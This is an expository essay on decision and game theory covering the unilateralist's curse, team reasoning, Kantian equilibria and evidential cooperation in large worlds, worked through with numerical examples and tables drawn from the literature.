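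Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain borderline cases, a best shared policy is stable against small joint changes if and only if it involves no randomising. For example, suppose ten robots get 1 if they all choose *a*, slightly more if one chooses *b* and nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If they all follow the same policy, they can achieve the split between *b* and *c* at most 39 percent of the time, so their best shared policy is to choose *a*, which is stable. To see how common instability is, the researchers generated random symmetric games with two to five players and two to five actions. The best shared policy they found involved randomising in 36 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the size of the game.

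### The unilateralist's curse

In Psy-Kosh's problem, a single dissenting decider can reduce the donation to nothing. In other cases, a single agent can commit the whole group to something harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many others could have done. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

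Suppose an act would be harmful and each of *N* agents independently has a probability *p* of judging it to be good. If each acts on her own judgement, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If ten agents each have an independent 10 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is about 65 percent. None of them is selfish, and their estimates may be right on average, but the most optimistic agent determines what happens. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

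The curse also works in reverse. If any one agent can block an act, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution, the group will do too few good things.

The curse depends on agents who take their own judgement at face value. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that this behaviour is not generally an equilibrium, even for pure altruists. Suppose good and bad acts are equally common, and all ten agents err 10 percent of the time. If Anna judges an act good, her decision matters only if nobody else acts, which means the other nine judged it bad. With nine judgements against one, she should be almost certain that the act is bad and hold back. A reader commented on the post that Bostrom and colleagues had already assumed naive agents and proposed this kind of reasoning as a remedy.

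The remedy is harder to use than it looks, because if everyone holds back, good acts never happen. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, applied the theorem about joint policies to this situation. For the ten agents, with a good act worth 1 and a bad one costing 1, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Good acts that happen | Bad acts that happen | Average result |
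|---|---|---|---|
| Act if you judge it good | Nearly 100% | 65% | 0.17 |
| If you judge it good, act with probability 0.26 | 93% | 23% | 0.35 |
| Only the tallest agent decides | 90% | 10% | 0.40 |
| Majority vote | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 0.50 |

Acting with probability 0.26 is the best policy that all ten can share without communicating. It is an unstable equilibrium, because they would do better if one became more likely to act and another less likely. Leaving the decision to one agent gives the best result possible without communication, but any of the ten could be that agent, so they need a convention to pick one. If the other nine ignore the convention and act on their own judgement, Anna can do little about it, since always holding back only raises the average from 0.17 to 0.19.

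### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for groups in which any member can act or block alone. Under it, each member should become less likely to do so, enough that the group as a whole is no longer biased towards acting or blocking. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

The agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often fails because they don't know who the others are, or because they still disagree after talking. If the question is whether to publish something dangerous, sharing the evidence may itself cause the harm.

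They can instead correct their own estimates, as careful bidders do, by asking what the act is probably worth if everyone else has judged it to be bad. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the values of possible acts and the errors in estimating them both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, while two agents should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1. To make this correction, the agents must know roughly how many others there are and how reliable they are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage the calculation.

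The remaining approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule that the tallest decides is their deliberately silly example. They take three other rules more seriously:

- Defer to existing laws and customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
- Promote a majority vote among those able to act, and respect the result.
- If a vote is impossible, imagine one, and act only if you think a majority would agree.

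The imagined vote requires no communication, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. The vote still restrains anyone who realises she is unusually optimistic. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its risks at a conference in Asilomar the next year.

It is also unclear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, this excludes people who never acquired the ability because they thought the act was wrong, as well as everyone else the act would affect. But a country that intends to act whatever the result arguably should not have a vote.

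### Objections to conforming

Much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should leak them. If he had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have improved history overall. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have imagined a vote among a wider group. The curse might also have done some good by offsetting excessive respect for authority, which they think is weaker in science today. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, gives the historical record more weight and argues that lone initiatives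 have benefited society on balance.

The disagreement depends partly on how common good initiatives are. If 90 percent of the acts in the worked example were good, the average result would be 0.83 with everyone acting on their own judgement and 0.80 with only the tallest deciding. A majority vote would still be best, at 0.90. But if a bad act did twice as much harm as a good one did good, the tallest agent would again do better than ten acting separately. Hornbein's examples are therefore stronger evidence against some ways of conforming than others, and they are weak evidence where a single mistake could be disastrous.

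Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already control the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. Countries that negotiate likewise have to share information before any of them acts. He argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where such protections are missing. His examples include experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous, leaded petrol in the 1920s, and future artificial intelligence, which he thought would combine all three conditions.

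## Asking what everyone together should do

Agents cannot infer from a shared goal which of several equilibria to expect. Anna and Ben face this problem in the earlier game of High and Low, which pays each of them 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low and nothing otherwise. Anna should choose High if she expects Ben to, but what he does depends on what he expects of her, so her reasoning is circular. Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that the players' rationality, as game theorists define it, does not imply choosing High. In experiments, the overwhelming majority of people still choose it.

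They blame the question that each player asks, which is "What should I do?" If Anna asks "What should we do?" instead, the answer is plainly that both should choose High. In team reasoning, a player works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does her own part of it. The basic version has four premises:

1. Anna belongs to a group.
2. Every member identifies with the group, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single goal.
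3. Every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. Exactly one combination of actions achieves this.

The last three must be common knowledge, so that each member knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Anna then concludes that she should do her part.

Suppose Anna and Ben are playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the group's payoff is the sum of their individual payoffs. That sum is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so both should cooperate. Anna can reach this conclusion without treating her choice as evidence about Ben's.

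Team reasoning differs from altruism, though both lead to cooperation in this game. If Anna alone wanted the highest total, she would cooperate whatever Ben did, because her cooperation always adds 1 to it. The two can lead to different choices in a dilemma that Gold and Sugden consider, with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0. The players' average there is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if only one cooperates. Two altruists each trying to maximise that average should both defect if each expects the other to, whereas two team reasoners cooperate.

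### Groups with unreliable members

The economist Michael Bacharach dropped the assumption that everyone reasons as a member of the group. In his version, each player independently reasons as a member with probability *w*, and otherwise does what is best for herself. Members choose the plan with the highest expected group payoff, allowing for the chance that some players won't do their part.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, non-members defect. If the plan is for members to cooperate, the expected total is

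4*w*² + 3 × 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)² = 2 + 2*w*.

If the plan is for members to defect, the total is 2. If the plan is for only one of the two players to cooperate when she is a member, the total is 2 + *w*. Members should therefore cooperate for any *w* above zero.

The result is different in a stag hunt where two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 2. Suppose non-members hunt hare. If members hunt stag, the expected total is

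6*w*² + 2 × 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 4(1 − *w*)² = 6*w*² − 4*w* + 4.

If everyone hunts hare, it is 4. Members should therefore hunt stag only if *w* is above 2/3.

| *w* | Dilemma: members cooperate | Dilemma: members defect | Stag hunt: members hunt stag | Stag hunt: members hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2 | 3.66 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 2 | 4.64 | 4 |

A lone stag hunter loses 2 and benefits nobody, while a lone cooperator loses 1 but gives the other player 2, so the group gains at her expense. If *w* is 0.1, a member of the dilemma group expects 0.2 and a non-member expects 1.2. Whenever *w* is below 1/2, members expect less than the 1 each would get if nobody reasoned as a team. Gold and Sugden note that Bacharach's rule can require a player to cooperate even when she is almost certain that the other is free riding.

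An individual reasoner would also need more than a 2/3 chance that her partner will hunt stag. But *w* is only the chance that he is a member. She would still have to guess what members do, whereas a team reasoner can work that out.

Sugden's version protects members from exploitation by making their commitment conditional. Gold and Sugden compare it to a treaty that binds the countries that have ratified it only once enough have done so. Anna will do her part only if she has reason to believe that Ben endorses the same reasoning and will act on it, and that he has reason to believe the same of her. If *w* is 0.1, she has no such assurance, and Sugden's rule does not prescribe cooperation. However, two willing cooperators may both defect because neither has enough evidence about the other.

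### Who "we" are

A player can't begin team reasoning until she has settled which group she belongs to, and theorists disagree about how she does so. The philosopher Donald Regan held that morality settles it: each person should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating, for the good of everyone. Bacharach thought it was a matter of psychology. A player may see the Prisoner's Dilemma as a problem "for us" or "for me", much as people see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit, and she doesn't choose which. She is more likely to see it as a problem "for us" if she notices that both players would gain from cooperating, and less likely if she notices that the other player could double-cross her. In the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, people form a group by publicly expressing commitment, which agents who cannot communicate are unable to do. Sugden allows assurance to come from experience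 as well. If people in some town usually give strangers directions, a newcomer has some reason to expect it of the next person she asks.

Bacharach's account also has to explain how a member knows *w*. He suggested that seeing the problem as "for us" gives a player some sense of how likely others are to see it that way. Anna would then be using her own way of thinking, though not her final choice, as evidence of how Ben thinks. If she overestimates how typical she is, she may hunt stag alone.

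Members must also decide whose interests count. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player. Suppose only two of the three are members. If both contribute, each gets back the 1 she put in, so a team that cares only about its own members has no reason to contribute. If the members care about all three players, they should contribute, because each unit adds half a unit to the total. The third player, who keeps her own unit, then ends up with 2.

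### Kantian optimisation

The economist John Roemer proposed a rule that needs no group payoff. In *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer 2019), each player considers only her own payoff and asks which action she would like everyone to take. If every player would choose the same action for everyone, that action is a simple Kantian equilibrium. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. In symmetric games, the rule picks the same outcome as superrationality, and as the similarity equilibrium when similarity is 1, but Roemer does not argue that the players are bound to choose alike.

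He proves that if each player always gains from the others doing more, or always gains from their doing less, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for some players and worse for none. Contributing to a public good is an example of the first case. Suppose some unequal set of contributions were at least as good for everyone as the Kantian one. The largest contributor would do even better if everyone else matched her, since she would pay the same and the others would pay more. She would then prefer that common contribution to the Kantian one, which contradicts the definition. Fishing on a shared lake is an example of the second case. Each boat reduces the others' catch, so self-interested fishers fish too much, and each would like everyone to fish less.

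Unequal agents usually disagree about which action everyone should take. Roemer (2010) addressed this case by defining what he later called a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, a set of contributions that no player would like to see all multiplied by the same factor. For example, a fisher who wants to work 10 percent longer asks whether she would like everyone to work 10 percent longer.

Suppose Anna and Ben pay into a common fund, and each gets *a* × ln(total) minus his or her own contribution. Anna's *a* is 1 and Ben's is 3, so he values the fund three times as much. If everyone's contribution were multiplied by *r*, Anna would get

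ln(*r* × total) − *r* × (her contribution).

The slope of this at *r* = 1 is 1 minus her contribution, so she wants to keep the present scale only if she contributes 1. By the same calculation, Ben must contribute 3. The total is 4, which also maximises the sum of their payoffs, 4 ln(total) − total.

In the Nash equilibrium, each player contributes only while an extra unit is worth more to that player than it costs. Ben stops when the total reaches 3. At that point an extra unit is worth only 1/3 to Anna, so she contributes nothing.

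| | Anna pays | Ben pays | Anna's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow Nash | 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Both follow Kant | 1 | 3 | 0.39 | 1.16 |
| Only Anna follows Kant | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Only Ben follows Kant | 0 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

The Kantian outcome is efficient, but Anna is much worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, so a self-interested Anna would not agree to adopt the rule even if Ben's compliance were guaranteed. Both would do better than in the Nash equilibrium if she paid 0.2 and Ben paid 3.8, but the Kantian rule does not produce those payments.

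The answer also depends on what counts as everyone doing the same. Roemer has another version in which players consider adding the same amount to every contribution. Anna would then want a total of 2 and Ben a total of 6, so no outcome in which both contribute passes the test. Roemer regards the simple rule as natural, but not the versions for unequal agents. He offers those as advice a planner might give, and the planner would need to know everyone's preferences. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, adds that Kantian equilibria can be computationally intractable, and that players can lose a great deal if they fail to coordinate.

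### When only some players follow the rule

If only Anna follows the Kantian rule, Ben pays 1 less and the fund stays at 3, so she has just given him 1.

Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, show that a Kantian can sometimes avoid this by measuring contributions from a different starting point. Suppose each unit contributed is worth 1 to both players, and contributing *x* costs the contributor *x*²/2. A Nash player always contributes 1, so two Nash players get 1.5 each. Two Kantians each contribute 2 and get 2. A Kantian who applies the usual test against a Nash player contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, while the Nash player gets 2.12.

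Now suppose she scales only the part of each contribution above the Nash level of 1. The Nash player's part is zero, and scaling leaves it at zero, so she can no longer imagine him contributing more. She lowers her own contribution to 1, and both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still contribute 2 each, but contributing 1 each also passes the test, so they have to pick the better outcome. With this change, Kantians never do worse than Nash players in a mixed population, and they do better if they sometimes meet each other.

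But Sloev and Lianos assume that players can see each other's type. If Anna mistakes Ben for a Kantian and contributes 2, she gets 1 and he gets 2.5. The new starting point protects her only if she correctly anticipates what he will contribute, which agents in this position can't check.

Roemer thinks that few people follow the rule unconditionally. *How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer 2015) describes most people as "conditional Kantians", who follow it once a large enough share of others do. Suppose 10 percent of a population always follow the rule, 20 percent never do, and the remaining 70 percent have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share *q* follow the rule, then 0.1 + 0.7*q* will want to, and the two shares are equal when *q* is 1/3. If the unconditional followers became conditional too, only 0.8*q* would want to follow it, and cooperation would shrink to nothing. Roemer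 calls the unconditional followers "saints". They can sustain cooperation among far more people than themselves, but only if the others find out what they do.

He finds some support for the rule in an experiment with a trust game. One player gives some of her money to another, the experimenters multiply the gift, and the recipient may return any amount. A Kantian who does not know which role she will have would want the giver to give everything and the recipient to split the proceeds equally. In 11 of 34 games the giver gave everything, but only three of those 11 recipients returned the Kantian amount. In six of the 34 games, the giver gave something and got nothing back. A self-interested player who expected a generous return would also have given everything, so the givers' behaviour is weak evidence that they reasoned as Kantians.

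### "What if everyone did that?"

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested whether people ask "What if everyone did that?" when they judge others. They used situations where an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. They also refined the question to "What if everyone felt free to do that?" For example, society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone can safely feel free to become one because few people want to.

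In the main experiment, participants read about 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. One of the 20, John, wants to use it. In one version, none of the others are interested. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. In both versions, John knows nobody else will use the hook, so he would do no harm by using it. 76 percent of participants judged it acceptable for him to use it when the others were not interested, compared with 44 percent when the others wanted to use it too.

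Participants might have taken the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproved of the hook. In a second experiment, Levine and colleagues therefore kept the others' interest in the hook and their refusal to use it the same, and varied only whether widespread use would destroy the fish. John's act was acceptable to 51 percent of participants when widespread use would destroy the fish and to 93 percent when it would not.

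A third experiment showed whose interests people consider. John now ran a tour boat and wanted to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it, though his own business would not suffer. Other people's interest in using the oil still lowered the share of participants who approved, from 71 to 42 percent. Roemer's rule would give a different answer, because a Kantian John would ask only whether he himself would like everyone to use the oil.

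The effect is large, but only some people show it. In a further experiment, each participant judged several cases with different numbers of interested people. Fifty-five percent always found the act acceptable and 18 percent never did. The other 27 percent changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to do harm.

Evidential reasoning can't explain these judgments, since John already knows what the others will do. Team reasoning doesn't explain them well either, because if the other 19 are certain to refrain, the best plan for the group is to let John use the hook. The participants who condemned him seem to have been applying a standard of fairness, under which nobody may claim a freedom that would be harmful if everyone had it. But they were judging a fictional stranger and had nothing at stake. Shafir and Tversky's students, who played for themselves,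 seldom cooperated with someone they knew had cooperated.

### Rational choice or moral commitment

Binmore called the argument that rational players can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game", since a player's payoffs already include any concern she has for the players' total payoff. Gold and Sugden reply that the game's payoff table describes what she wants as an individual. When she reasons as a member of a group, the group is the agent, and its payoffs are different. Gold and Sugden consider individual and team reasoning equally valid, but based on incompatible premises about who is acting.

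This defends team reasoning against the charge of incoherence but gives Anna no reason to adopt the team's premises. Bacharach did not claim that people ought to identify with any particular group, and Sugden treats team reasoning as something they may or may not endorse.

Roemer's position has shifted. In 2015 he described playing the Kantian strategy as "motivated entirely by self-interest" and argued that it was not irrational. In his 2019 paper, he accepted that Nash equilibrium is the rational solution of a game that really is played only once, and wrote that many people follow the Kantian rule because they think it is right. In *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier* (2020), he admitted that he had been ambiguous about this. He still locates morality in how people choose rather than in what they want, partly because no simple change to unequal players' preferences,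 such as making each care about the total, turns the Kantian outcome into a Nash equilibrium.

The later position is easier to defend. If Anna's choice neither affects Ben's nor is evidence of it, she needs a reason to cooperate other than her own payoff.

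## Compromise between agents with different goals

Anna and Ben each know that the other exists and what the other wants. Agents whose reasoning resembles Anna's may also live so far away that she can never observe or identify them, and they may want quite different things. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that she should still take their goals into account because doing so serves her own. Defenders now call this evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

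Oesterheld starts from a variation on Hofstadter's letter. Each of twenty participants cares only about her own bank balance, and can either add $5 to it or add $2 to each of the other nineteen balances. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Under EDT, a participant should cooperate if her evidential link to each of the others is above 5/38, or about 0.13. With only one other participant, she should defect even against an exact copy, because she would give up $5 to get $2.

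### The argument from a large universe

The first of the argument's four premises is that the universe is large enough to contain vast numbers of civilisations that can never affect each other. This could be true because space is infinite or because, as some physicists think, there are many universes. But in an infinite universe, infinitely many copies of Anna might gain a dollar each. Their total gain would be infinite, and by ordinary arithmetic it would be no larger if they gained two dollars each. In their list of objections and answers, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) reply that this is a problem for anyone who makes choices in an infinite world. Treutlein avoids it by assuming a finite number of agents.

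The second premise is that some of these distant agents make decisions much as Anna does. Oesterheld thinks such similarity seldom matters between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices. But Anna has hardly any other evidence about a civilisation she can't observe.

Third, the agents' goals must differ, and must concern what happens in distant places. Someone in another galaxy can help Anna if she wants there to be less suffering, wherever it occurs, but not if all she wants is to eat ice cream. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* makes the stronger assumption that if an agent could affect distant regions enough, those effects would dominate its choice.

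The last premise is that EDT, or another theory under which Anna should cooperate with a near-copy, is correct. A causal decision theorist rejects this premise because nothing Anna does can affect these agents. Nguyen and Aldred cite a reply by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues that even someone who thinks EDT is probably wrong should act on it, because far more is at stake if it is right. They would not apply this reply to someone who is nearly certain of CDT, though they think such certainty is unjustified.

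Oesterheld illustrates the argument with an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can either reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 to her, or create a flourishing society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents with other goals. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art already has plenty of it and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If each helps the other's cause, both do far better by their own standards. Under EDT, a link of just over 0.01 between their choices would be enough to justify helping.

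### From one partner to many

Most compromises are less one-sided. Suppose I can either pursue only my own goals, which is worth 1 to me and nothing to you, or follow a compromise, which is worth 0.7 to each of us. You have the same choice. If we both pursue our own goals, we get 1 each. If we both compromise, we get 1.4 each, because each of us gets 0.7 from our own action and 0.7 from the other's. But whatever you do, I gain 0.3 by not compromising, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

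By compromising, I give up 0.3 and gain 0.7 times the strength of the evidential link between me and the other agent. Compromising is therefore better if the link is above 3/7, or about 0.43, which is a high threshold for an agent on another planet.

Having many partners lowers the requirement, but not as simply as in the letter game, because some of them share my goals, and I lose 0.3 each time one of those compromises too. Suppose *N* other agents share my goals, *N* share yours, and my link to each of them is *L*. If I compromise, I lose 0.3 directly and 0.3*NL* through the agents who share my goals, and I gain 0.7*NL* through those who share yours. I come out ahead if *NL* is above 0.75. With a link of only 0.01, 76 agents of each kind are enough.

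Nguyen and Aldred also argue that if my choice has a small chance of making a difference to each agent's choice, and these chances are fairly independent, I can be confident that it makes a difference to many of them. They borrow Oesterheld's comparison to a box of a million balls. If each ball has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue ones. If instead my choice makes a difference either to all the agents' choices or to none, I am taking a small chance of a huge gain, and many people distrust arguments for doing that.

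Treutlein's model, in which players are unsure of each other's types, gives the general condition. Each player stands for a civilisation, and everyone's payoff is the sum of what each civilisation contributes to it. With many players, Anna's own contribution hardly matters, and a compromise benefits her type if

(expected gain from players of other types) > (expected loss from players of her own type).

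Both sides depend on how likely she thinks it is that another player has each type. If she were certain that everyone shared her goals, she would have nobody to trade with.

In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally likely types of agent. A selfish act contributes 3 to the actor's own type and nothing to the other, while a cooperative act contributes 2 to both. Suppose Anna is certain that everyone will choose as she does. With one other player, she expects 4 from cooperating and 4.5 from acting selfishly, because there is a 50% chance that the other player shares her goals and would serve them better by acting selfishly. With ten others, she expects 22 from cooperating and 18 from acting selfishly. Each additional player adds 2 if everyone cooperates and 1.5 if everyone acts selfishly, so Anna does better by cooperating when there are at least three others.

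### One set of weights for everyone

Real agents have many more options than "compromise" and "don't", and they must settle on one compromise without talking. Treutlein first studies this for players who know each other's goals. In an example based on his, Anna has 10 units of resources and Ben has 5. Each can divide their own units between Anna's goals and Ben's. A unit spent on Anna's goals always adds 1 to her payoff. Spending on Ben's goals has diminishing returns, and a player who spends *y* units on them adds √(2*y*) to his payoff.

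If Anna and Ben each spend everything on their own goals, she gets 10 and he gets √10, or about 3.16. Both can do better, because the first half unit Anna spent on Ben's goals would be worth 1 to him, while the last half unit he spends on them is worth only about 0.16. In the best compromises, Anna and Ben spend equal amounts on Ben's goals. If each spends between 1.25 and 2.5 units on them, both are at least as well off as they would be without a compromise.

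| Compromise | Each spends on Ben's goals | Anna gets | Ben gets | Weight on Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anna 0, Ben 5 | 10 | 3.16 | – |
| Best for Anna | 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 | 1.92 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 2.02 | 10.96 | 4.02 | 2.01 |
| Best for Ben | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 | 2.24 |

The last column describes each compromise in another way, as a weighted sum of the players' payoffs. For example, if both players maximise Anna's payoff plus 1.92 times Ben's, they reach the Nash bargaining solution. An older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports using such sums. If a compromise goal ranks one option at least as high as another whenever the first is at least as good for everyone, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the individual goals.

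Oesterheld argued that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum, and Treutlein proves it for payoffs that add up across regions. If players use different weights, they exchange one person's payoff for another's at different rates. Suppose Anna could give up 1 of her payoff to add 3 to Ben's, while Ben could give up 2 of his to add 2 to hers. If they did both, each would be better off by 1. Such opportunities disappear only when the rates are equal, which means equal weights. (The proof requires that players can adjust their choices smoothly. Otherwise slightly different weights may do no harm.)

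The loss from unequal weights can be small. If Anna uses the weight that is best for her and Ben uses the one that is best for him, she gets 11.25 and he gets 3.82, slightly less than under the Nash bargaining solution.

### Choosing the weights

A weight of 1.92 means nothing until someone fixes the units of each payoff, and utilities have no natural units. One proposal that Oesterheld discusses is to rescale everyone's payoffs so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, then add them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave a cooperator worse off than having no compromise. His example has two players with two actions each:

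| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both pursue their own goals | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 changes course | −1 | 3 |
| Only player 2 changes course | −3 | −1 |
| Both change course | −4 | 2 |

The two columns vary equally, so rescaling changes nothing important and the second row has the highest sum. In that row, player 1 would give up 1 and get nothing back. No outcome is better for player 1 than the first, so there is no bargain to make. A rule that only rescales payoffs does not reflect this, because it doesn't account for what the players would get without a compromise.

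Treutlein therefore turns to bargaining theory. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. For Anna and Ben, the gains are 1.31 and 0.68. It is the only solution that satisfies four conditions:

- No other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.
- Changing the units in which a player measures her payoff makes no difference.
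- The solution does not depend on which player is called player 1.
- Removing options that nobody would have chosen does not change the result.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces the last condition and makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could have gained. Treutlein thinks it treats shared goals badly. Suppose two of three players have the same goal, and the three must divide a surplus of 1 between that goal and the third player's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the shared goal a half, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds.

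Ben would still prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in the table, and neither player can ask which solution the other is using. Treutlein hopes that the Nash solution is a focal point, an answer that stands out so clearly that separate reasoners settle on it. It is simple, several sets of conditions lead to it, and it emerges from models in which players take turns making offers. He adds that it turns up in more than ten times as many search results as its rival, but concedes that this may only reflect John Nash's fame and his solution having come first. I would put little weight on the search results, because they are evidence only about economists on Earth. Treutlein calls the broader argument a judgement of psychological plausibility.

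The Nash solution also depends on what would happen without an agreement, which is hard to define when nobody actually bargains. In an example from Nguyen and Aldred, a distant agent can keep $1 and also give us $1 at no cost to itself. We might regard doing both as its default, while it regards its default as keeping $1 and giving us nothing. The two sides would then measure their gains from different starting points.

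Some players may also do better by leaving the general compromise and making one among themselves. Treutlein proves that a compromise no group would want to leave always exists if payoffs add up across regions and those who leave expect the worst efficient response from the others. If they instead expect the others to go back to pursuing their own goals, such a compromise may not exist, because an agreement between two players can harm a third.

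Requiring a compromise to be one of Spohn's dependency equilibria does not narrow the choice of compromise. In these equilibria, every action a player might take is best conditional on taking it. The only Nash equilibrium in Treutlein's model is essentially for everyone to pursue their own goals at home. He generalises Spohn's theorem to show that any compromise is a dependency equilibrium if every type expects at least as much from it as from the Nash equilibrium. This includes the Nash bargaining solution and all the other compromises in Anna and Ben's table, even those in which one of them gains nothing.

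In practice, nobody could calculate the weighted sum for a universe of unknown agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* instead recommends rules of thumb, such as helping other cooperators' goals considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and not harming those goals for a small gain.

### How doubt shrinks the gains

Anna must also allow for the fact that few agents may have the goals she is trying to help. Treutlein analyzes a case with two types that have equal resources, where the value of spending on either goal grows with the square root of the amount spent. If each type assigns probability 1/2 to another player being of the other type, each should spend half its resources on the other's goals.

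By symmetry, the Nash solution here is the share *s* of resources given away that maximises

(1 − *p*)√(1 − *s*) + *p*√*s*.

The first term is what Anna expects from players of her own type, and the second is what she expects from the others. Without a compromise, she would expect 1 − *p*.

| Belief in the other type (*p*) | Share spent on the other's goals | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
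| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Anna's gain from compromise falls much faster than her belief *p*. When *p* is low, she expects to meet fewer agents who could help her, and each of them gives her less because it is just as doubtful about her. Armstrong called this a "double decrease". The size of the effect depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value grows with the logarithm of spending, the first few resources spent on a neglected goal are worth much more than later ones, and Treutlein finds that the gains fall more slowly.

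### When the agents' situations differ

The meaning of "you compromise if I do" is less clear when Ben's resources, options and neighbours differ from Anna's, because it is harder to say which of his choices would be equivalent to hers. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden deals with this by counting a way of deciding as an action. Anna's choice to spend 1.85 units on Ben's goals may have no counterpart in his situation, but both can adopt the rule "be more inclined to help the goals of agents whose choices resemble mine". If Anna adopts it, this is evidence that Ben does too, and each can then work out what the rule requires in their own situation.

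Finnveden uses this idea to find out when two groups can make a deal that benefits both. Suppose 100,000 agents share Anna's goals and 1,000 share Ben's. Any agent can give up some of its own payoff to add five times as much to the other group's. The link between two agents is 0.5 if they share goals and 0.2 if they do not. Under the proposed deal, each member of the larger group gives up 0.01 and each member of the smaller group gives up 1.

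If Anna accepts, she loses 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 500 from her group's sacrifices and gains 1,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 1,000 from Ben's group. If Ben accepts, he loses 1,000 × 0.5 × 1 = 500 from his group's sacrifices and gains 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1,000 from Anna's group, so both should accept. With other group sizes, they would need to adjust how much each member gives, but some deal would still benefit both as long as the link between the groups was more than a fifth of the link within them. The threshold is a fifth because helping gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up.

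One agent's choice can also be evidence about another's without the reverse being true. Nguyen and Aldred imagine that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie. If she follows the rule "help the agent whose choice is evidence about mine", she should expect Bob to follow it too, and so to help her. If she helped Bob instead, she would have evidence that Bob helps Charlie, which doesn't benefit her.

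Oesterheld similarly concludes that cooperators should help agents who cannot help them in return, because a cooperator's willingness to do so is evidence that others will help her when she has nothing to offer. This is hard to reconcile with Treutlein's concern about groups that leave, since a group would gain most by excluding agents who contribute nothing. A cooperator therefore has to decide whether excluding them is evidence that others will exclude her.

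### Are similar reasoners mostly those who want the same things?

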